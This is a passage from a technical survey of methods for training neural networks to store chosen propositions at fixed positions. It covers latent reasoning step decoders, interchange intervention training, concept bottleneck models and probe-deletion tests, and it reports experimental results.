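These propositions are slightly odd because "0.3 × 120 = 36" is true regardless of the problem, so the informative claim is that this is the first calculation needed to solve the watermelon problem. The step doesn't mention watermelons because the training set, GSM8k-Aug, reduces the solutions of its 385,000 problems to bare equations. The decoder is a language model and can do some arithmetic, so once it has written "0.3 × 120" it may be able to work out "36" without getting it from the latent token. A correct reading therefore shows that the latent token contained the numbers to be multiplied and the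 operation, but not necessarily the result.

Wei and colleagues added this decoder to two existing methods, Coconut and CODI. Coconut first trains on written steps, then replaces them with latent tokens one at a time, but no label ties a given latent token to a given step. CODI trains one model to solve problems both in words and with latent tokens, and pulls the hidden states from the latent solution towards those from the written one.

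Without the step decoder, Coconut's accuracy generally improved as the number of latents rose from one to four, but with five, training could collapse, and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. In the failed model, the latents had become nearly identical, with an average distance between them of 4.2, compared with 28.3 in a five-latent model that had trained normally. They mostly encoded numbers and had lost the operators, which indicate whether to add or subtract. With the step decoder, the average distance was 32.8, and training remained stable with up to eight latents.

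The next table shows accuracy on the GSM8k-Aug test problems. The last column is for models that write their steps out in full.

| Model | Method | Without step labels | With step labels | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
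| Llama 3.2 3B | CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

Step labels helped in every row. Coconut gained eight or nine points, while CODI gained only 0.6 to 3.4, probably because it already gets a good deal of guidance from written reasoning. Latent reasoning overtook written reasoning with GPT-2 but remained well behind it in the two largest models. All of these models are small by current standards, and the problems are school arithmetic.

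The smaller gains seem to be real. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reran the CODI comparison with their own training set-up. Accuracy rose from 40.9% to 42.1% with GPT-2 and from 53.9% to 56.0% with the 1-billion-parameter Llama.

Accuracy depends on the choice of decoder. For the 1B Llama model with CODI, a decoder of the same size raised accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but decoders with 3 and 8 billion parameters lowered it to about 50%. Wei and colleagues suggest that a decoder of a different size represents things differently and is harder to match. Alternatively, a stronger decoder may fill in more of each step unaided, which puts less pressure on the latent token to encode it. Adding labels therefore does not guarantee an improvement. An improvement also would not show that the model gets its answer from the labelled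 latent tokens, since it may bypass them.

### How strictly to fix the position

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) attaches each step to the earliest place in the input where a reader could infer it, rather than assigning step $k$ to latent token $k$. The paper's example is "A coin's state is heads. Alice flips, then Bob flips." The label "heads" goes after the first sentence, "tails" after Alice's flip and "heads" again after Bob's. By the same rule, WorksAs(Greg, nurse) would go at "nurse". Another language model or a simple program decides where the labels go.

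Their model reads the input in short chunks. A small module writes any new conclusion in words, and another compresses it into vectors that the model adds to the next chunk. In training, the correct conclusions replace the model's own, so the model can train on all the chunks at once. The researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on sequences of up to 10 flips and tested it on sequences of up to 100. It was right 98.4% of the time. A model that wrote its steps after reading the problem scored 12.4%, and one that answered directly scored 54.7%, not much better than guessing. On ordinary mathematical problems, written steps did better, scoring 60.5% against 42.2% for the new method. Keeping a running record evidently suits tasks in which one state changes repeatedly.

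Other designs vary the decoder. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026), each latent position must predict one token of a reasoning step through the model's own output layer, so no separate decoder is needed. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) applies the rule of one step per latent to problems with images, and again the decoder receives neither the image nor the question.

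Li, Chen and colleagues think the rule is too rigid. Problems differ in length, so a model with a fixed number of latent tokens must sometimes fit several steps into one token, and at other times it has tokens left over with no label. (Wei and colleagues noticed that the leftover tokens repeat the answer.) Li, Chen and colleagues instead learn a set of reference vectors and describe every latent token, and every token of the written solution, by how similar it is to each vector. Training then makes latent tokens resemble the parts of the solution they match best. A latent token can match several parts, and vice versa. Early in training the method favours matches that keep the original order, but this preference gradually fades to zero.

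The looser method was more accurate than SIM-CoT, scoring 44.4% compared with 42.1% on GPT-2 and 46.7% compared with 42.1% on a small Qwen model. With the 1B Llama model the difference was only half a point. But the looser method has no decoder and does not assign each latent token its own step, so a researcher would again have to search for what the model had concluded at step 2. The accuracy results favour intermediate supervision in general, but give little evidence that the improvement comes from fixing the position.

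Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, help explain why some supervision is necessary. When they trained GPT-2's latent tokens using only the final answer, the model did no better than one with no reasoning steps. The training signal was concentrated on the first latent token and much weaker for the later ones, so the later ones were poorly trained. The paper also compares two ways of tying a latent token to a reasoning step. One, used in SIM-CoT, trains the latent token so that a decoder can reconstruct the step's words from it. The other trains the latent token towards a fixed vector that a separate frozen encoder computes from the step. Reconstruction worked better, and the fixed target tended to compress the latent tokens into a narrower range that held less information.

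A designer should therefore probably specify what must be readable at a position and leave the encoding to training. Even this may restrict the network. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) describes the hypothesis that one latent token can hold several possible lines of reasoning at once, because the model does not have to settle on a word. Training the token to match a label that names a single step discourages it from holding several.

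### Choosing the direction in advance

Researchers can also choose the coordinates. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tried this on very small networks that take in a colour, compress it to four or five numbers and reproduce it. They wanted "red" to lie along the first of those numbers. One of their arguments for doing this during training is that networks form patterns of connection early that are hard to reshape later.

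Their networks rescale each hidden state to length 1, which gives a vector $\hat{z}$. If $\hat{v}$ is the direction chosen for red, here $(1,0,0,0)$, then each example labelled red adds the loss

$$1 - \hat{z}\cdot\hat{v}$$

which is zero when the hidden state points exactly in the chosen direction. Another term keeps the hidden states of different colours from bunching together. Apart from these two constraints, the network can arrange its colours as it likes. It needed remarkably few labels. About 83 red examples out of 96,064, less than 0.1%, were enough, and the intended arrangement appeared in all 60 training runs. This is the kind of repeatability that Shani finds missing from features discovered after training.

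Because the researchers knew the direction for red, they could remove red simply by projecting that direction out of the hidden states, without a search or a probe. The average squared error on red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network had output neutral grey instead. Errors on lime, purple and the other colours tested stayed at zero. These figures come from a model that the researchers picked out of the 60 partly for how selective the intervention was, though selectivity was high in the other runs too.

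Permanent removal was less selective. Setting the weights for the first dimension to zero raised the error on red by 0.33 and on cyan by 0.34, because the network had also been using that dimension for cyan, a case of leakage. To prevent this, the researchers added a fifth dimension and a loss that pushed every other colour away from red's dimension. Deleting red's dimension then destroyed red and left cyan intact. The 83 labels had been enough to put red in the chosen position, but keeping other information out required a constraint on every training example.

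Extending the method from colours to propositions would not be straightforward, because a direction for "nurse" would not show who the nurse is. Reserving a dimension for each whole proposition would use up most of a hidden state, even with Feng and colleagues' small vocabulary. A designer would presumably have to train the network to use a system of links between words instead, and the colour experiments do not show how well that would work.

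### Separating the labels from the rest of the training

A network trained with extra labels has usually had more training overall, and a probe may score higher for that reason alone. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, show how large this effect can be. They continued training Llama-3-8B on sentences in which they had replaced words with related ones, such as "trainer" for "coach", and gave control models the same amount of extra training on repeats of the original sentences. They then fitted probes to tell nouns, verbs and adjectives apart.

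At the last layer, probe accuracy rose by 1.46 or 1.76 percentage points in the models with substitutions, depending on where the replacement words came from, and by 1.52 points in the controls. Without the controls, the substitutions would have seemed to cause an increase that was almost entirely due to further training. The substitutions did not label parts of speech, so the experiment is not a direct test of supervised localisation, but it shows that a claim about labels needs a control with the same amount of training. The SIM-CoT comparisons partly meet this standard because both versions learn from the same problems. A stricter control would keep the decoder but give it steps from the wrong problems.

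A control of this kind reduces the apparent benefit of extra supervision in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which trained small recurrent networks by rewarding them for success at tasks with a hidden state. On simple tasks, an extra loss for predicting the true state added almost nothing, because the networks had already learned to track it from reward. On a harder task, reward alone left the state barely readable, with a probe score of 0.14. The researchers then let the network observe a symbol that revealed the state one time in ten, and added a loss for predicting the symbol. The score rose to 0.47, but it rose to 0.38 with the same observations and no extra loss. The loss made a larger difference in unfamiliar conditions, where it increased average reward from 0.61 to 0.80. As with the adventure games, extra supervision helps most when the task needs the information and ordinary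 training has trouble teaching it.

There is also some doubt about whether a designer should put labels only where the information is wanted. Jiang (2026) trained four-layer networks on sequences of two kinds of bracket, as described in an appendix to *Refit the Probe*. The proposition was which kind of bracket had been opened most recently and not yet closed. Jiang tested for it with a linear probe at closing brackets chosen so that the answer depended on something at least eight tokens back and could not be found by simple counting. Chance accuracy was 50%.

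The choice of label mattered. In transformers trained to predict the kind of bracket, the probe reached 96% accuracy at the third of the four layers, compared with 54% in transformers trained on the same sequences to predict how many brackets were open. This contrast did not reappear in models with 1.4 billion parameters. Jiang then varied which tokens had labels. Labelling only the tokens where the probe was later applied gave 73% accuracy at the second layer, while labelling every token where a bracket was open gave 99%. Accuracy was still 98% when Jiang kept a random 2% of these labels, far fewer than in the version that scored 73%, so the number of labels does not seem to explain the improvement.

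Jiang concludes that which tokens carry labels matters more than how many do, but adds that this explanation came after the results and needs its own test. The explanation also does not fit Mamba, a different kind of network, in which accuracy rose steadily from 67% to 84% as the share of labels increased. The measurements are narrower than the conclusion might suggest, because all the labels applied to the networks' outputs and none to a hidden state at a chosen layer. The probe scores measure how early in the layers the information becomes readable, and by the last layer it was perfectly readable whether the labels were at the tested tokens alone or everywhere. Still, someone who wants a proposition to be available early in the network might do better to scatter a few labels across the text than to put them all at the one token that will be probed.

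## Training so that the stored proposition controls the answer

Training with labels can make a network store WorksAs(Greg, nurse) at a chosen position, but the network may still compute its answer without using that stored proposition. Two methods address this. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses swaps of hidden states as training examples and trains the network to change its answer when the stored proposition changes. Concept bottleneck models pass only the labelled propositions to the part of the network that produces the answer.

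### Swaps as training examples

Interchange intervention training starts from a causal model, a small program that specifies how the answer should depend on intermediate facts. The program has variables and a rule for computing each one from others. For the Greg passage, it could have a single intermediate variable, Greg's occupation, which it takes from the text and outputs when asked what Greg does. The designer also chooses an alignment $\Pi$, which assigns each variable $V$ to a position $\Pi(V)$ in the network, such as certain coordinates of the hidden state at "nurse".

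Each training example needs two inputs, called the base and the source. Suppose that the base is "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and the source begins "Greg is a pilot." Training then goes as follows:

1. Run the causal model on the base, but give the occupation variable the value it has for the source. The causal model answers "pilot".
2. Run the network on the base, but replace the hidden state at the chosen position with its value from the source.
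3. Compare the network's answer with "pilot" and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

The base passage still says that Greg is a nurse. If the network answers from some other copy of the occupation, it will output "nurse", and training will penalise that answer.

Let $\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of a model $M$ on base $b$ when $V$ has the value it takes on source $s$. With $C$ for the causal model and $N_\theta$ for the network, the loss is

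$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(C, b, s, V),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big)$$

and researchers usually add the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs. Training works out corrections to the weights by going backwards from the answer. Here the corrections pass through the later layers first, then split at the swapped hidden state and continue into both the base run and the source run. One update can thus improve the reading of the position as well as the writing to it.

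The loss contains no probe and no label for the hidden state. The only quantity it takes from the causal model is the output under the intervention, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes of the corresponding accuracy score. The position gets its meaning entirely from its effects. In the terms of Chalmers's survey of theories of content, swap training fixes what a state does, whereas label training fixes what information it carries.

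Interchange intervention accuracy measures how far training has succeeded. For a set of inputs $X$, it is

$$\frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s \in X} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{IntInv}(C, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)\Big]$$

where $\kappa$ picks the network's highest-scoring answer and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two sides agree and 0 otherwise. If the score is 1 over all pairs, the causal model is what Geiger and colleagues call a causal abstraction of the network. That is, every swap changes the network's answer exactly as the causal model predicts.

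Zero loss guarantees that the network agrees with the causal model on every swap in the sum. No term can be negative, so a sum of zero means every term is zero, and a term is zero only when the network gives the causal model's answer. The guarantee covers one variable at a time and does not extend to other pairs. Realistic tasks have far too many pairs to check, and the loss rarely reaches zero. *PLOT* (2026) warns that high accuracy on the tested pairs supports a correspondence between network and causal model but does not establish an exact one.

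### Right answers that fail the swap test

The smallest example in the paper is a network that computes AND. It takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should say "true" only if both are true. It has two hidden units,

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and says "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is greater than zero. The causal model stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then applies AND. The alignment matches these variables with $h_1$ and $h_2$.

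| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (true, true) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| (true, false) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| (false, true) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| (false, false) | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

All four answers are correct. A probe that classifies a unit as "true" whenever it exceeds 0.25 also reads the stored values of both units without error.

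If the base is (true, true) and we replace $h_1$ with its value from (true, false), the answer should stay the same, because the first input is true in both cases. But the sum is now 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0, and the network outputs "false". This happens because $h_1$ also depends slightly on the second input. The original sum for (true, true) clears the threshold by only 0.05, so it falls short without that contribution.

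Each unit has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so 32 swaps are possible. Three fail for each unit, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 26/32, or 81.25%. The worst failure combines $h_1$ = 0.45 from (true, false) with $h_2$ = 0.50 from (false, true), a pair of values that no single input produces. The sum is −0.05, although the answer should be "true".

One training update on that swap fixes all six failures. It raises the two large weights to 0.5012 and 0.5512 and changes the bias from −1 to −0.9488, and the network now multiplies the units by 1.0231 and 1.0256 before adding them. The same swap now gives about 0.13, and the answers to the four ordinary inputs remain correct. The loss is still above zero because the network could be more confident, so zero loss is sufficient for a causal abstraction but not necessary. The small weights are still 0.05, so each unit still carries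 a trace of the other input, but the trace is now too small to determine an answer.

### Labels and swaps on the same task

Geiger and colleagues compared swap training with label training on three tasks. The most informative is MNIST-PVR, in which each input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer to the answer, which is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right if it is 7 to 9.

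The training set leaves out some digits in some positions, and the test uses the missing combinations. For example, the top-right digit is never 1, 2 or 3 in training, so a network can fit the training set perfectly while learning that the answer is never 2 when the pointer selects the top right.

The network was ResNet18, a standard design for recognising images. The researchers divided one of its early layers into quadrants, one above each of the four images, and aligned each quadrant with a variable for the digit in that image. One such proposition is "the top-right digit is 2". In the label version, four linear classifiers predicted the digits from the quadrants, and their errors changed the network's weights. In the swap version, the contents of any quadrant could replace those of any other, because all four variables hold the same type of value. Another version used data augmentation,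 pasting digits from one grid into another and training on the resulting images without editing hidden states.

| Training | Correct answers, training set | Correct answers, shifted test | Correct swaps, training set | Correct swaps, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Labels | 99.64% | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Swaps | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
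| Swaps and labels | 99.60% | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |
| Swaps, each quadrant separate | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| Data augmentation | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |

Label training failed completely on the shifted test, while swap training solved most of it. The last two rows suggest that swap training helped by giving the network practice with digits in new positions, so its success may not show that a network has to use a proposition in order to generalise. When the researchers swapped each quadrant only with the same quadrant of another grid, accuracy on the test was 0.09%. The improvement depended on moving digits between quadrants, which let the network practise with a 2 in the top right even though no training image had one there. Data augmentation gave the network similar practice and reached 90.90% without swapping hidden states. The label version had a separate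 classifier for each quadrant, so the labels gave no indication that a 2 in one place is the same as a 2 in another. A single classifier shared by all four quadrants would have been a fairer comparison.

The swap scores on the training set are better evidence of whether the network uses the stored proposition. Training with labels raised the score from 88.80% to 89.35%, so it left the route to the answer almost unchanged. Training with swaps that kept each quadrant separate changed the route as intended, raising the score to 99.47%. But this effect did not extend to unfamiliar combinations, where the score was 16.88% and the stored proposition had almost no control over the answer.

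Labels had a larger effect in ReaSCAN, a task in which a network reads a command such as "walk to the small yellow square" and produces a series of moves on a grid. The causal model has variables for the target's size, colour and shape, and for its vertical and horizontal distance from the agent. The researchers assigned each variable to specific coordinates of a hidden state. Size, colour and shape each got 25 of the 75 numbers in the hidden state at the noun, and the two distances each got half of the hidden state at the start of the output.

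The four tests used commands or routes missing from the training set: yellow squares, small cylinders, targets to the south-west, and routes of more than ten actions. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of correct action sequences, followed by the percentage of correct swaps.

| Training | New colour | New size | New direction | Longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 56.0 / 44.3 | 41.7 / 35.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.7 / 0.3 |
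| Labels | 76.9 / 68.4 | 39.5 / 45.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 9.1 / 0.2 |
| Swaps | 74.1 / 70.6 | 65.7 / 65.2 | 0.3 / 5.2 | 10.2 / 4.8 |
| Swaps and labels | 80.4 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 75.3 | 14.7 / 11.8 | 25.8 / 8.5 |

On new colours, labels raised the share of correct swaps by 24 points, almost as much as swap training did. Making information easy to read can evidently lead a network to use it, although the label loss doesn't require this. On new sizes, swap training made a large difference but labels helped little. Combining the two worked best on all four tests, but the network still failed on most examples with new directions or longer routes. The researchers ran each version only three times, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

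In the third task, MQNLI, a network must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". An intermediate step is to see that happily eating some stale bread entails eating some bread. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model with 12 layers, to store the relation between the two verb phrases in the hidden state at the first sentence's verb. With swap training at layer 6 or later, answer accuracy and interchange accuracy were both close to 100%. Data augmentation also produced near-perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy, so these networks solved the task in some other way, which nobody could have discovered from their answers.

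The choice of position greatly affected the results. Only early layers worked in MNIST-PVR, while the earliest layers worked worst in MQNLI. For ReaSCAN, the paper reports that performance depended substantially on the alignment and on how the researchers paired the inputs. Researchers may therefore have to try several positions, with a new training run for each, even though training a proposition into a chosen position was meant to save them from searching for it afterwards.

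### Later uses of swap training

An early extension gave a language model explicit knowledge of spelling, since the letters inside a token are not directly visible to it. In *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reserved half of each hidden state in the first layer of a small T5 model for letters, with 16 numbers per letter. To teach the model to reverse strings, they might take "abc" as the base and "def" as the source, and replace the slot for "c" with the slot for "d". The correct output is then "dba". As in MNIST-PVR, a letter could move to a different position, so the model had to represent "d" the same way wherever it occurred.

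With swap training, accuracy on reversing strings of familiar tokens rose from 49.3% to 59.7%. It rose from 0.3% to 28.0% with unfamiliar tokens, and from 2.9% to 72.6% on unscrambling words. For unfamiliar tokens, the researchers filled the letter slots by hand, using the average vector for each letter. They could do this only because they knew where the letters were, so these gains come partly from the fixed positions and partly from better training. Models that read and wrote text letter by letter still did far better at reversal, scoring above 97%. On spelling mistakes that depended on context, swap training raised accuracy from 36.6% to 46.6%, while the much larger GPT-3 scored 78.4% without it.

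Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a gap in the guarantee. Ordinary swap training never intervenes on parts of the network that have no variable assigned to them, and these parts can still influence the answer. Their illustration is a network that should compute $3x + 2$. Suppose that the aligned part stores $3x$, and two other parts store $x$ and $-x$, which the network adds to the result. The extra parts cancel in every run, including every swap of the aligned part, so interchange accuracy is perfect. Yet swapping just one of them would change the answer. Their stricter version adds a loss for each unaligned part $U$,

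$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\; \mathrm{IntInv}(N_\theta, b, s, U)\Big)$$

where $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base. In other words, swapping an unaligned part should have no effect.

Gupta and colleagues used this loss to build 86 small transformers with known internal mechanisms, on which other researchers can test methods for analysing finished networks. On 16 tasks, they compared models trained with and without the loss, all of which reached 100% interchange accuracy. Parts outside the intended mechanism often affected the output in models trained without the loss, but had little effect in models trained with it. Replacing hidden states with their average values confirmed this. Replacing them with zeros did not, which may mean that parts outside the intended mechanisms still contribute slightly, although researchers widely regard the zero test as unreliable. Each model performs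 only one simple task. Extending the method to a general language model would require a causal model of everything the network needs to do, because the loss would suppress any useful part that the designer had left out.

Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, tried swap training on a network that predicts the blood glucose of simulated patients with type 1 diabetes between 30 minutes and two hours after breakfast. Their causal model was a simulator with 13 variables, such as the glucose in the intestine and the insulin in the liver, and the network had one module for each variable. With a simplified simulator that lacked some feedback loops, swap training reduced the average error at every time, but the ranges overlapped and there were too few runs for a test of significance. With the regular simulator, no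 version of the network improved on every measure at every time. The swap loss fell without reaching zero and stayed highest for glucose in the blood and tissues, so even partly successful swap training can show which variables the network has learned poorly.

Several recent papers use swaps to train something other than the model under study. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) froze a classifier of images and text and trained a separate system to explain its decisions. The system contains a copy of the classifier's final stage, which is trained to respond to swaps as the original does. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) learns a reversible transformation of a language model's hidden states, so that swapping a few of the transformed coordinates transfers one feature between inputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* uses swaps to find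 directions that carry a concept in a frozen model. These methods use the same kind of training signal as supervised localisation, but they are post-hoc because the model's own weights don't change.

### Answering from named concepts only

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of labelled concepts, then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied this design on two datasets in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One has 36,369 observations from knee x-rays, which the network grades for arthritis from 0 to 3. Its ten concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as "the wing is black". Each concept is a proposition when applied to a particular image.

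The first part of the network, $g$, turns an image $x$ into one number per concept. The second part, $f$, computes the answer, $f(g(x))$, from those numbers, so the image can affect the answer only through them. If a user notices that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, they can change the number for bone spurs, and $f$ will compute a new answer from the corrected numbers.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

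- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and $f$ to the answers, with the true concepts as $f$'s input.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ using $g$'s predictions as its input.
- Joint training fits both at once, with the loss

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x), c_j\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $c_j$ the correct value of concept $j$. This is the general loss for supervised localisation, and only the restriction on what $f$ receives is new. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary network without concept labels and fitted linear probes to it. They also trained one with concept labels but no bottleneck.

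| Model | Knees: error in grade | Knees: error in concepts | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, with probe | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Labels without a bottleneck | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

Knee errors are root mean squares, and knee concept errors are in standard deviations. Probes on the ordinary network predicted concepts clearly less accurately than the bottleneck did. This supports training a network to represent chosen concepts when the designer knows beforehand which ones will matter.

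The last row shows that training with concept labels isn't enough to make the concepts control the answer. This network identified birds better than any other in the table, so the labels probably helped it. But correcting its concept predictions doesn't change the answer, because no other part of the network uses them. A partial bottleneck, in which the final stage receives both the concepts and the image, doesn't solve the problem either. If someone corrected "bone spur", the final stage could still detect the bone spur in the image.

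### Correcting a concept

To simulate corrections by an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the recorded true values. On knee x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They had used separate data to find which corrections helped most. Most of the true values came from a single radiologist's readings, so a radiologist working with such a network might do better than either alone, but no radiologist took part in the experiment.

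Independent training gave the most accurate grades once all ten concepts were corrected, although it was slightly less accurate when none were. The advantage after correction probably arose because its second part, $f$, learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. In the sequential and joint versions, $f$ learned from predicted values, which can look quite different from true ones. Corrections helped less when $f$ was a simple linear function, even though accuracy before correction was similar, and the researchers could not explain why.

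Corrections failed in a joint model with $\lambda$ set to 0.01 instead of 1. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. The bottleneck was still in place, so the answer depended entirely on the ten numbers, but training had put so little weight on the labels that the numbers no longer meant what their names suggested. A bottleneck guarantees that the network uses whatever is stored in the concept units. It does not guarantee that the units store the named concepts, or that they store nothing else. (This second problem is leakage, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that it can arise when a model with graded concept values learns everything jointly.)

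Bird concepts were harder to correct. In the sequential and joint models, the concept units hold unbounded scores, so it is not obvious which value means "true". The researchers used the 95th percentile of a unit's training values for "true" and the 5th for "false", which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still describes as the usual practice. They corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups before accuracy improved much. Converting the scores to probabilities before passing them to $f$ made corrections more effective, but raised the error without correction from 19.9% to 22.4%. The results are also somewhat optimistic because the simulated expert never makes mistakes and all birds of one species have the same concept labels.

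Another experiment tested whether the bottleneck reduces the influence of irrelevant information. The researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, using one type of place for each species in training and a different one in testing. The joint bottleneck still got 48.2% of the test images wrong, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network. Birds of many species have black wings, so that concept appears against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any of them. A different choice of concepts might have given no protection against misleading backgrounds.

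Training can also change how a network reads a concept without changing the part that stores it. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a way to correct concepts in a finished network using a small set of labelled examples, then fine-tunes the network so that corrections improve its answers more. The version tested leaves the network's representations unchanged and changes only how the network responds to them. On chest x-rays, corrections to the finished networks worked only after this fine-tuning.

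### What each method guarantees

A bottleneck's architecture guarantees that nothing outside the concept units can affect the answer, whatever the input or weights. Swap training constrains behaviour, so its guarantee covers only the swaps on which the network gives the right answer. This limit can matter a lot. On the version of MNIST-PVR with separate quadrants, the score fell from 99.47% to 16.88% when the combinations of digits changed.

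Swap training tests what the stored information means as well as whether it influences the answer. If the network stored Laura's job at the position meant for Greg's, many swaps would give the wrong answer. The joint bottleneck with a low $\lambda$ had a comparable fault, which showed up when correcting the concepts made the grades worse. Accuracy on ordinary inputs would not have revealed this fault, so interchange accuracy would be a useful check on a bottleneck too.

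Swap training is also easier to apply to language than a strict bottleneck. A causal model can have a variable for Greg's occupation and let the rest of the answer depend on the passage in whatever way the network learns. A strict bottleneck has to include everything the answer might need. Ten features may be enough to grade a knee, because radiologists use those features to assign the grade. But a network that received only a list of occupations could not answer why Greg became a nurse, even if the passage explained it. Large language models built around concepts have this problem on a much larger scale.

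Swap training requires a correct causal model. In a bottleneck, the designer supplies only the concepts and the network learns from data how the answer depends on them, but in swap training the designer has to supply that dependence too. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) tries to avoid this requirement by having networks learn from the effects of interventions on themselves. Esponera and Cinà warn that if the causal model is wrong, training will align the network with the error. For example, a causal model that inferred people's gender from their occupation would train the stereotype into the network, and the network could still score 100% on interchange accuracy.

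## Does a finished model use what a probe reads?

Swap training and bottlenecks build a link between a stored proposition and the answer. An ordinary network has no such link built in, so a researcher who finds WorksAs(Greg, nurse) with a probe has to test separately whether the network relies on it. The usual test is to ablate the direction the probe found. Researchers conclude that the network relied on the information if accuracy falls sharply, and that it did not if accuracy barely changes. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information.

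### Deleting one direction leaves the information behind

Jiang checked this assumption by fitting a second probe after the deletion. Most of the networks were small, with four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers, and Jiang trained them on three synthetic tasks. In Parity, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs at each point whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In Dyck, it outputs how many brackets are currently open. In S3, it tracks the order of three objects as they change places. In each task, the probe reads the quantity that the network has to track.

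The second probe did as well as the first, though it should have done no better than guessing if the deletion had worked. In the first layer of a transformer trained on Dyck, probe accuracy was 1.000 before the deletion and 1.000 after refitting. In the last layer of a Mamba network trained on Parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, the second probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first's. A probe that separates several classes uses several directions, and deleting them all at once did not remove the information either.

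A hidden state with only two numbers is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose that it stores a fact $y$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false, in both places, so that $h = (y, y)$, and that the probe happens to use the first number. Deleting the probe's direction gives $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second number. The effect on the network's answers depends on which number the later layers read:

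- If they read the first number, accuracy collapses, although the hidden state still contains $y$.
- If they read the second number, accuracy stays the same, although the network depends on $y$ completely.

Deleting the direction of a probe that weighted the two numbers equally would have removed both copies, because projecting $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ out of $(y,y)$ leaves $(0,0)$. Both probes would have been perfectly accurate before the deletion, so a researcher can tell which kind they have only by refitting a probe afterwards.

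Jiang's networks showed both patterns. Deleting one direction reduced their accuracy by about a third on Dyck and by at most 4.9% on Parity and S3, but almost never affected the refitted probe.

A small drop in accuracy can also come from deleting a direction along which the hidden states hardly vary. Researchers often rescale each coordinate before fitting a probe, and converting the result back to the original scale can exaggerate coordinates that barely change. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on Parity, the hidden states varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 0.02%, which doesn't show whether the model used parity. The result can also depend on an arbitrary choice of layer. In four-layer Mamba networks trained on Dyck, the "best" probe layer was sometimes the third and sometimes the fourth, because probes could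 be perfectly accurate at both. Deletion lowered accuracy by 12% to 14% at the third layer and had no effect at the fourth.

### Deleting everything a linear probe can find

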